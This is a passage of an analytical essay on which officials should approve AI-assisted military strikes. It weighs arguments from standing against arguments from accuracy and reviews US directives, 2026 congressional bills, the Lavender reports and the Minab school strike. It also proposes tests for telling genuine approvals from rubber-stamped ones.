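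| Strike | Who decides | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Starts or widens a war, kills another state's political leader, or uses a nuclear weapon | President or prime minister, with the legislature where the constitution requires it | The whole country bears the consequences |
| Kills a named person outside a battlefield, with the consent of the state where he is | Defence minister | The country takes its war to a new place, but probably does not start another |
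| Would kill more civilians than the campaign's orders allow | Defence minister | Ministers set the limit, so going beyond it is also their choice |
| Stays within the limits but gives up something other units need, such as surprise | Theatre commander | The cost falls on units that no captain commands |
| Hits an ordinary military target in an authorized campaign | Unit commander, who may use a machine | A higher official has already accepted the reason for killing |
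| Stops an incoming missile | Unit commander, who switches the system on and approves no single shot | Only questions of fact remain |

Under this scheme, the file on the militia leader has been going to the wrong office, the defence minister's. A strike without the neighbouring state's consent risks a war, so the minister should pass the decision to the head of government unless the cabinet has already accepted that risk.

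The third row fits the principle badly. When a strike kills foreign civilians, most of the harm falls on people whom no official of any rank represents. The decision goes to a minister because the minister's public will share responsibility for the deaths, but the civilians may not accept that reason.

A president has the standing to decide all these cases, but a president who has to approve hundreds of strikes a day will not really decide on any of them, and the officer nearby often knows more. A drafter also has to name a substitute for each official, because the official may be asleep, ill or dead.

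### What the American rules say

Under the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before fielding. The directive reserves these decisions to senior officials but does not require any official to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called an officer "simply wrong" for saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize an engagement.

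The directive's guidelines are meant to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which is a reason of accuracy. A perfect machine would have no unintended engagements, so it would not need the guidelines. The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify whether that judgment is there to catch mistakes or because a person ought to decide. A perfect machine would make the requirement pointless only if its purpose is to catch mistakes.

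Weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. This exemption matches the treatment of the incoming missile in the argument from standing, but the drafters may have included it simply because they thought these systems were reliable.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). It also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the revision curtailed commanders'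 judgment over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, raised the complaint that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no revised directive appears to be public.

Congress may get ahead of the Pentagon in setting rules for military AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill that includes a framework for the technology. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the framework would require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the military would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to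 "maximize uses" of the technology.

"Commanders and operators" could mean almost anyone in uniform, though the phrase about responsibility sounds like it refers to standing. An unauthorized captain who launched the attack on the militia leader would be exercising human responsibility in some sense. The phrase comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 4 June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that Kelly's bill comes closest of the year's proposals to defining human control. The requirements it identifies as doing this, such as training and design features that help people understand the weapon, concern competence rather than standing.

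The rival bills are more clearly split between accuracy and accountability. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained human operators, which a perfect machine would satisfy by definition. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a clear chain of command, which accuracy cannot provide. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the committee's draft, is quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* as saying that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Her objection is to machines making these decisions, and it gives no reason to reserve them to a president rather than a captain.

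The only outright prohibition in the committee's draft that bears on lethal decisions would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It has no exception for a system that proves reliable, which suggests a reason other than accuracy, though the senators may have thought that no test could be good enough. Gillibrand had proposed barring AI from choosing nuclear targets as well, but the draft would not do so. That omission matters more for standing than for accuracy, because a president who decides to launch but lets a machine settle which cities or silos to destroy, and why, has decided only part of what the country is about to do.

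None of this was law when Congress entered the last weeks of 2026. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and Kelly himself voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the two chambers' versions as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's text gives the Pentagon more freedom but would extend the directive to mission planning. That could cover software that draws up target lists for people to approve. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging members to put safeguards in the final bill. A November summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, still cited the Senate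 version by its bill number.

The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and this command would operate them through the existing commands. This suggests that theatre commanders would still approve strikes. Hegseth has since announced his own Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that if Congress does not legislate, the officials setting up Hegseth's command expect him to "delegate available authorities as necessary".

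### Strikes outside war zones, and the UN talks

The United States has repeatedly changed which officials must approve the same kind of strike outside war zones. Under President Obama's 2013 guidance, the heads of the national security departments had to agree before an agency could kill a named terrorism suspect, and the president decided if they disagreed or if the suspect was an American. President Trump replaced this in 2017 with rules that let commanders strike under approved plans for each country. In 2022, President Biden generally returned the decision to the White House. Press reports in early 2025 said that Trump had loosened the rules again and given commanders more freedom, but the administration does not appear to have published the current rules.

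These policies mixed the two kinds of reason. Obama's guidance required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would die, a standard of accuracy. Sending disputed cases to the president had more to do with who should decide. But all of these were executive policies that the next president could withdraw. Rosen writes that she left the White House aware that any successor would have "near limitless authority" over the machinery of targeted killing. If standing is the reason for reserving such strikes, it would be better to put the rule in a statute, because reserving a decision to an official achieves little if that official can hand it to someone else at will.

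According to The Cove, 42 states issued a joint statement at the United Nations in September 2025 calling for "meaningful human control". NATO's principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Neither formula specifies which office should make the decision, and either could rest on a fear of mistakes or on a belief about who is entitled to kill. This vagueness probably helps diplomats, because the UN expert group works by consensus and states can agree to the same words for different reasons. The group's mandate was to report elements of a possible agreement to a review conference in 2026.

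### What reserving strikes costs

Suppose a campaign produces 1,000 proposed strikes. If officials decided them all, they would wrongly approve 20, and a machine would wrongly approve 5. The number of extra wrongful strikes that come from reserving decisions to officials is

extra wrongful strikes = n × (h − m),

where n is the number of reserved strikes, h the officials' rate of wrongful approval and m the machine's. Reserving all 1,000 costs 1,000 × (0.020 − 0.005), or 15 extra wrongful strikes. Reserving only the 30 gravest costs 30 × 0.015, or 0.45 on average, which is roughly one extra wrongful strike in every two such campaigns. For a perfect machine m is zero, and the figures rise to 20 and 0.6.

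The figures are invented, and they are more favourable to the machine than some real ones. According to Just Security, early tests of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, found that it identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent. If officials make fewer mistakes than the machine, the formula gives a negative number, which means that reserving strikes saves lives.

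Reserving strikes for officials also delays them. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting could move faster than human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. An official who spent ten minutes on each target would need almost seven days without sleep to review them all, but only five hours to review 30.

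Suppose that waiting for an official loses the chance in one reserved strike out of ten.

| | Reserve all 1,000 | Reserve the 30 gravest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful strikes, if the machine wrongly approves 5 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Extra wrongful strikes, if the machine is perfect | 20 | 0.6 |
| Chances lost to delay | 100 | 3 |

If a wrongful strike kills four people and a lost chance lets the militia kill two townspeople, then reserving the 30 gravest strikes for officials leads to six extra deaths from delay and only 2.4 from error, even if the machine would have made no errors. The deaths from delay are also easier to reduce, because an official can often decide early. If the head of government approves the strike on the militia leader in advance, it can go ahead as soon as the machine finds him.

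The calculation leaves out strikes that officials wrongly refuse. It also assumes that officials err as often on the gravest cases as on the rest. They might make fewer errors on the gravest cases because they have more time and advisers for each one, or more errors because an election is approaching.

### Whether standing is worth the price

Fifteen extra wrongful strikes would be very hard to defend. Most of the 1,000 strikes raise only questions the country has already settled, so reserving them would add almost nothing to standing. An increase of 0.45 is small by comparison, but it still means people will die who would have lived if the machine had decided.

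Communities do accept losses like this so that decisions are made by those entitled to make them. Police who need a judge's warrant to search a house, for example, will sometimes arrive too late. But warrants also protect the public that bears those losses. When a minister wrongly approves a strike, the people killed are usually foreigners, while the rule protects the standing of the minister's own public. It is difficult to justify those deaths to the families by saying that the rule gives voters in another country control over their own wars.

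A drafter can avoid most of this by requiring both the official and the machine to approve a strike. The official still decides whether to kill, and the machine can only block a strike. Wrongful strikes then cannot exceed the machine's own 5 in 1,000, and with a perfect machine there are none. Delays and wrongly refused strikes still cause harm, mostly to the state's own soldiers and townspeople. It is fairer to ask them to bear that harm because they belong to the public that claims the right to decide, although the border towns would bear much more of it than the capital.

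The machine doesn't need standing to kill in order to veto a strike, just as a safety catch doesn't need it to stop a gun from firing. But the veto should cover only strikes that are wrong on every reasonable view. In the earlier case, reasonable people disagreed about whether saving ten townspeople justified an attack that would kill four civilians. If the machine could block that attack, it would be making the choice the rule was meant to reserve for an official.

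Without such a veto, the seriousness of a strike counts against reserving it. Let k be how many times worse an error is among the 30 gravest strikes than among the other 970. Reserving the 970 would lead to 14.55 more wrongful strikes, while reserving the 30 would do as much harm as 0.45k of those. If k is above about 32, reserving the 30 does more harm than reserving the 970. An error that starts a war could easily be that bad. Reserving strikes on grounds of standing therefore gives the official the decision in the cases where a mistake does the most damage and a more accurate decider would be most valuable.

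A defender can answer that the gravest strikes also raise the most questions with no correct answer, such as how much risk of war a country should run. The machine's advantage is in establishing facts, which it can report to the official. That reply works for a decision to attack a neighbour's territory, but less well for a nuclear launch on a false radar warning, where the most important fact is whether missiles are coming. Someone drafting the rule would have good reason to let a reliable machine veto such a launch, and the Senate committee's ban on AI decisions "to initiate" a launch does not obviously forbid that.

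Officials also cannot always tell beforehand which strikes are grave. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that on the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base in Minab and killed 175 people, most of them girls. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed outdated information. The building had once belonged to a military compound, but no longer did by 2016. According to Just Security, later reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Officials working from the old entry would have seen an ordinary military target, one of the 970, and no list based on standing would have sent it to a minister. Preventing such strikes requires better checking of ordinary targets, by people or machines, whoever holds the authority.

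### What people in nine countries think

Public opinion might seem a quicker way to choose which strikes to reserve. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, and the researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand.

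Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The three that did not involve lethal force were analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

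In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Its average rating, though, fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Support for the six uses together depended most on whether people thought AI benefits society, and next on how hawkish they were. Agreement with three similar statements, one of them that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, was almost unrelated to this overall support but predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support.

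The sample did not cover populations in active war zones, or those of Russia, Israel and India. Jungherr and colleagues note that the lethal system in their study was defensive, and that an offensive one would probably have met more opposition on principle.

A more basic problem for a drafter is that the survey doesn't show why respondents gave the autonomous system low ratings, or which officials they think should approve a strike. Someone who rated the system low might have feared that it would kill the wrong people, or might have thought that no machine should decide, however accurate. Researchers could test this by telling half the respondents that the system never makes a mistake and seeing how much higher they rate it than the other half do. None of the six descriptions mentions an official's rank, so researchers could also ask whether a captain or a president should approve the strike.

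Better survey questions would still measure approval, not legitimacy. If the captain attacks the militia leader without authority and 80 per cent of the country approves, the captain has still made a decision that belonged to someone else. A head of government who follows the proper procedure and orders an unpopular strike has made a legitimate decision, and may lose the next election over it. Survey respondents do not make the decision, have no duty to study the file, and cannot be called on to explain their answers. The people a strike would hit are not in the sample. In China, where support for military AI was comparatively high, citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so their approval does not show that those leaders decide in their name.

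Public approval can still matter to a rule-maker, because a rule that most citizens find absurd will probably not last. Widespread unease about autonomous killing is also a reason for a legislature to debate it. If the legislature then votes to reserve certain strikes, the rule's authority comes from the vote.

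## What the official must do, and how to tell an empty approval

Suppose the legislature passes the rule, and the file on the militia leader goes to the head of government with the machine's recommendation on the first page. The head of government is late for a dinner, reads only the word "strike" and signs. The approval complies with the rule because it came from someone entitled to give it, but it is doubtful whether the head of government has decided anything. What more they should have done depends on why the rule exists.

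### A check and a decision

On the epistemic argument, the official is there to catch the machine's mistakes, so a perfect machine would not need one. To catch mistakes, the official needs information from a source other than the machine, time to compare the two, and enough skill to notice a discrepancy. Suppose the machine wrongly recommends 5 strikes in every 1,000. An official with separate sources might catch three of the five, but one who reads only the machine's summary will probably catch none, because whatever misled the machine also shaped the summary. The job does not require high office, since two analysts, or a second machine trained on different data, might do it better than a head of government.

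The argument from standing requires four other things of the official. They have to understand whom the strike will kill and why, including, in this case, the shelling, the four civilians and the risk of war with the neighbour. They have to be free to refuse, because someone who would lose their job for any refusal is only passing on another person's decision. They have to adopt the reasons as their own, so that they could later tell a committee "I ordered it because the towns could not wait" without mentioning the machine. And they have to put their name and reasons on record before the missile lands, because anyone who explains a decision afterwards already knows how it turned out.

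None of this requires the official to double-check the machine's facts. If the machine is known to be reliable, the official can rely on its report that the leader is at home. An official can therefore fully make the decision and still be useless as a check on the machine's errors. An analyst could catch every error and have no view on whether the country should risk a war. A drafter who wants both a check and a decision should probably assign them to different people.

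### The idle official

A perfect machine seems to leave the official nothing worth doing. Suppose it reports that the militia will shell a hospital in the morning, that only an attack tonight can prevent this, and that the attack is required on every reasonable view. If the official approves, the attack goes ahead as it would have without them, only later. If the official refuses, patients die whom the attack would have saved.

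A defender might say that it matters for an official to adopt the decision, even if this changes nothing, but adoption has to involve more than a signature. The British monarch signs every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708, but nobody thinks that the King decides what the law is. Adoption is more like a student working through the proof of a theorem already known to be true. The proof doesn't make the theorem any truer, but the student can now explain it and answer questions about it. Similarly, an official who has followed the reasons for an attack, and found them sufficient while it was still possible to say no, can answer for it in a way that a press officer who learns the same reasons the next morning cannot. This has some value, though not enough to justify much delay. If the official's ten minutes of reading let the shells reach the hospital, the patients' families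 could reasonably say that the state should not have waited.

The dilemma also assumes that the machine's verdict settles what to do, but it doesn't when a strike is permitted but not required, as many are. If attacking tonight and waiting a week are both defensible, the official can refuse without being wrong, and approving makes a difference. Most strikes that standing gives a reason to reserve, such as those that risk a war, are plausibly like this. This seems the best reply to the dilemma, but it concedes the hospital case. It also suggests that a perfect machine should sort the files, blocking attacks that are wrong on every reasonable view, carrying out those that are required, and sending the official only the rest. Some officials would want to check the sorting, since people disagree about which views are reasonable.

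Another reply is that the power to refuse matters even if nobody uses it. A driving instructor's brake pedal matters even in a lesson where the instructor never touches it, because the pupil might have made a mistake. If the pupil could not make mistakes, the pedal would be hard to justify for that reason. A political reason for the power to refuse would remain, because a public that can stop the killing done in its name is better placed than one that cannot. But a legislature can hold that power over the whole programme without an official at every launch.

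Officials face a milder version of the dilemma long before any machine is perfect. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published essay, points out that a machine's good track record makes it rational to defer and weakens the urge to check. Officials know that if they overrule a machine with an excellent record, they will usually be wrong.

### Whose values the official signs for

An official has to know the reasons for a strike in order to adopt them. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) examines when a decision made with an AI tool is still the user's own, and separates this from who is to blame for the decision and who can justify it. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter named Susan uses software to rank applicants. On her own, she would aim for a diverse staff, sometimes put team spirit and specialist skills first, and be wary of workaholics. The software also weighs such things, but in ways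 she cannot fully see. If she follows its ranking, the company has a human decision-maker, but the choice does not reflect her judgement. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which arises when a tool has built-in values that significantly affect the outcome and that the user has not endorsed.

In the closer version of the militia-leader case, the machine recommends the attack if the threshold is two townspeople saved for each civilian killed, but not if it is three. A head of government who signs without knowing which threshold the machine used has not decided how much the four civilians count, although their deaths depend on it. Happening to favour the same threshold would not help, because in Zeiser's view the user needs to have seen what the tool treats as valuable, not just agree with it by accident.

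Zeiser offers three ways to close the gap. The tool can show its values so that the user can endorse them, the user can adjust the tool to match their own values, or the tool can supply facts without a recommendation. He is cautious about the first because current techniques can show, for example, which part of an image most affected a result, but the user wants to know whether that part should have mattered. Some tools may also have no reasons of their own to show. He describes a system that predicts which treatment doctors would choose for a breast cancer patient and presents the prediction as a recommendation. A targeting system trained on commanders' past approvals would have the same defect, because the official could learn from it that others had approved similar attacks, but not why this one was right.

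The second remedy suits strikes well, at least where a number is in dispute, because the government can set the number itself. The third is harder than it looks because, as Zeiser points out, even a tool that only describes has values built into it, for example in how its designers chose the data and how sure it must be before it labels a mole cancerous. A perfect machine would leave no doubt about whether the leader was at home, so no one would have to decide how sure it must be. But someone would still have to choose what goes in the file, such as whether to mention that one of the four civilians is six years old. Armies may also be moving away from purely descriptive tools. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists weighing the expected harm to civilians among the decisions for which armies are adopting AI.

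Zeiser thinks ownership comes in degrees, depending on how well the user understands the tool and shares its values. He leaves open which decisions require ownership, and accepts that a volunteer may be enough where people mainly want someone to hold liable.

### Control without approval

Wood (2026), in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that people can control an autonomous weapon without approving each strike, and that approving each strike does not guarantee control. He gives the example of an office thermostat. Whoever sets it to 72 degrees controls the temperature all day without touching it again. Likewise, a soldier who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square controls what it does, provided the soldier understands the weapon and sets sensible limits. If its sensors cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, the soldier should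 keep it away from building sites, or send it at night when farmers are not on their machines. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example is software that recommends targets for a human to approve. He argues that if the human simply defers, nobody is exercising meaningful control, even though a person makes every final choice. He describes such people as "meat-robots pressing buttons". Part of the problem is that the recommendation comes first and frames everything the human thinks afterwards.

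Wood considers the objection that someone also decides to use recommendation software and sets its parameters. He answers that whoever sends an autonomous weapon must think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits beforehand, since there will be no later chance, whereas the person approving recommendations gets involved only after the software has produced them. This is a claim about how people tend to behave, and there will be exceptions, such as a careless officer who launches a weapon without thinking these things through, or a careful minister who writes down a view of the file before looking at the recommendation. Wood grants that design and training affect whether such software makes its user a better judge or a cog. He also assumes that states act in good faith, which leaves out some of the cases a drafter has to worry about.

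Control is different from standing, since a captain who understood the weapon perfectly could control it without having any right to launch it. Wood's argument still helps someone who wants officials to decide. A cabinet that spends an afternoon on the terms of an order may exercise more judgement over the strikes made under it than an official who signs for each one.

### Seventy-two seconds

If a ministry assigns three officials to approve strikes, each on a ten-hour shift, together they have 3 × 10 × 60, or 1,800, minutes a day, assuming no breaks or interruptions. The table shows how long they can spend on each file, and how that changes if the ministry wants two of them to approve every strike separately.

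| Proposed strikes a day | Time for each, one official | Time for each, two officials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes each |
| 300 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes each |
| 1,500 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds each |

At 250 words a minute, an official can read 1,500 words in six minutes and 300 in 72 seconds. Three hundred words are enough to state the target, the reason for the attack and the expected deaths. But if the official has only 72 seconds, reading them leaves no time to think, or to ask a question and wait for the answer.

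The time an official spends on a decision doesn't settle whether it is their own. An air-defence officer can really decide in five seconds, having settled long ago what to do about incoming missiles, while a minister can spend an hour on a file and sign because everyone in the room expects it. A better test is whether the official would have noticed and thought again if the file had been different, for example if it had forecast fourteen civilian deaths instead of four. If not, the signature reflects no judgement about the civilians. An official with an hour would notice most changes that matter, one with six minutes would notice the large ones, and one with 72 seconds at the end of a shift might notice only a missing page. Whether the decision is the official's own is therefore a matter of degree, as Zeiser's account would suggest.

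A rule still has to set a minimum time for each decision. Suppose the drafter thinks that reading a file, asking one question, hearing the answer and reflecting takes at least 20 minutes. Three officials can then decide at most 1,800 ÷ 20, or 90, strikes a day. Deciding 1,500 would take 50 officials, and a country does not have 50 heads of government or defence ministers. The ministry would have to delegate decisions to people of lower rank, authorize most of the strikes in advance as a class, or carry out fewer strikes. Any of these seems better than pretending that three people decided 1,500 strikes.

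Reports from Gaza suggest that the smaller figures are plausible. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers spent very little time approving targets recommended by a system called Lavender. The Cove gives the reported time as about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the magazine's figures were "baseless in fact". The Cove does not try to settle the dispute, but argues that an army handling recommendations on this scale has to set out how its people exercise their authority over them, whether officers had 20 seconds or 200.

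### Minab and the hearing of 16 September

The attack on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026 brought the issue before the US Congress. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* puts the death toll at 157 or more, while other reports put it at 175. According to Common Dreams, The New York Times reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, through a targeting mistake. The next day, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target.

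Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command has confirmed that American forces in the war use AI to process large amounts of data. He also said that humans make the final decisions about targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026). His statements do not answer the lawmakers' question, because they describe the whole campaign and not this strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand for the results of the investigation, which the Pentagon had still not published in October. The public evidence supports the claims that a mistaken American strike probably hit the school and that American forces were using AI in the campaign, but it does not establish that AI selected the school.

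On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an undated notice for what appears to be the same hearing, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. It includes the erosion of human control over "life-and-death decisions" among the hearing's concerns. The commission added the +972 article on Lavender to its record.

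The witnesses' claim is plausible, but Minab is weak evidence for it. If an officer approved the strike from an outdated database entry, as earlier reports suggest, the approval failed as a check whether or not software was involved. It is less clear whether the officer made a real decision. An officer who read the entry, asked when anyone had last confirmed it and got a false answer would have made a real decision on bad information, but one who never looked at the entry would not have. The children would have died in either case, so only a record of what the officer read and asked could show which had happened.

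Several proposals in Congress would not require such a record. In July 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to ensure that humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the head of government who signed on the way to dinner also made the final decision, in the sense of acting last. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require a report on whether any AI system had selected targets or authorized attacks without a human's involvement or confirmation, but a 72-second approval might count as confirmation. A coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published comes closer to addressing this problem, because it asks for a human who has enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment"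 and is not "reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations".

### Signs that nobody decided

An outsider cannot see whether an official exercised judgement, but empty approvals usually leave traces. One is that the official never refuses. If the machine is perfect, this is not evidence of empty approval when the strikes are required, since an official who understood them would approve them all. It is stronger evidence when either choice is defensible. Suppose an official receives 30 such files, and someone exercising their own judgement would decline about one in ten. The chance that such a person would approve all 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. Approving all 30 is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but not proof, because the official may simply be hawkish. An official who knew about the test could also refuse one file in ten at random, so a reviewer should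 read the refusals as well as count them.

Missing reasons are a stronger sign of an empty approval, and so are reasons that would fit any strike. An official could write "Military necessity outweighs expected harm" in all 1,500 files. A reviewer can cover the target's name and check whether they can still tell from the reasons which attack the file is about.

Another sign of an empty approval is that no person is named, as when a ministry announces only that "the command" approved an attack. But a name alone proves little. *The Decision No One Authored* warns that tracing an outcome to a person who never exercised any judgement produces a scapegoat. Someone whose name is on every strike is probably such a scapegoat.

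A named official may have signed well-written reasons that an assistant drafted, so it matters whether any outside body can question the official. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Such questions can expose an empty approval only if someone has the power to insist on an answer.

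### What might make the approval real

Some remedies are easy to adopt. The ministry can show the official the file before the recommendation, which would reduce the framing that worries Wood, and can cap the number of strikes one person may approve in a day. The Cove suggests that operators state aloud the machine's confidence and the source of its data, and that the commander repeat each element before authorizing the strike. It also suggests that a legal officer ask the commander five questions, the last of which is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" Such questions are hard to answer without having thought about the case, but if the legal officer asks the same five on every file, commanders will soon have answers ready.

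The Cove would also require a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. This helps the epistemic argument if the second person has separate information. If both read the same summary, each may check it less carefully because the other is also checking. With a fixed staff, the rule also halves the time each person can spend on a strike. It does little for standing, because two people who each only partly make a decision can't substitute for one who makes it fully.

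A ministry could also test officials by occasionally sending them a file for an invented strike with an obvious error in it, such as a forecast of forty deaths beneath a summary that gives four. Airports do something similar when they project images of guns into ordinary luggage to test the staff who watch X-ray screens. The false file would have to look real to the official, and the system would have to ensure that approving it could never launch anything. This is the most direct test of whether an official reads the files. It works even with a perfect machine, whose real files would never contain such a mistake, but it shows only whether the official is paying attention, not whether they agree with the reasons for a strike.

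Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes remedies aimed at the public. By legitimacy he means people's belief that power is exercised rightfully, which is different from whether an official is entitled to decide. He argues that good performance does not produce this belief, and that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who cannot see the reasons for them. He recommends published principles, short letters of reasons in plain language, and an impartial second look for anyone contesting a decision. A government could publish the principles on which it approves strikes, and could send the sister of a dead civilian a letter of reasons. The second look is harder to provide. After a strike, it can change only the rules for later strikes. Before a strike, the people at risk cannot ask for it, so the ministry would have to appoint someone to argue on their behalf.

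### Telling the legislature

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing autonomous offensive cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The proposal does not cover missile strikes or purely defensive tools. The notice would confirm that the government had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the targets and the foreseeable harm, without disclosing the secret evidence. The committee could then publish a redacted summary.

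American law is already stricter for some strikes. Malik and colleagues cite a statute that requires the secretary of defense to give the defence committees in Congress written notice within 48 hours of any "sensitive military operation", a category that mainly covers attempts to kill or capture particular people. The committees receive a briefing on military cyber operations only once a quarter.

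Anyone can claim in a written notice that they considered the alternatives. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the committee question, in closed session, the people who reviewed the operation. A false claim is much harder to keep up through follow-up questions about what the alternatives were, who proposed them and why they were rejected. This remedy is the best suited to exposing an empty approval. It would still be useful if the machine were perfect, because the questions are about what the official thought, not whether the strike was correct. For strikes, the committee would need to question the approving official as well as the reviewers. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested the idea in secret oversight. They also note a well-known argument in political science that legislators prefer to wait for someone to raise an alarm, because looking for problems themselves takes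 time.

The larger obstacle is legal. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations under intelligence law. The laws that give the other bodies access to secrets often exclude current operations. In Britain, the committee can examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is not part of an ongoing one, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. Australia's law excludes particular operations altogether. Canada's is the most promising model, because a minister who blocks a review of an ongoing operation must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify at the moment of authorization. If the duty depended on an internal finding, a government could avoid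 it by never completing the finding.

This timing works well for strikes authorized in advance. If the cabinet orders a machine to find and kill the militia leader, the committee could learn of the order during the search. It could not stop the strike, since the minister may postpone its review until the operation is over, but it would have a dated record of who gave the order and what harm they expected. Notices about individual strikes would be much less useful in a large campaign. A committee that received 1,500 a day would have no more time to read them than the three officials had, so the duty should cover orders that authorize whole classes of strikes and the few strikes that the law reserves to a named office.
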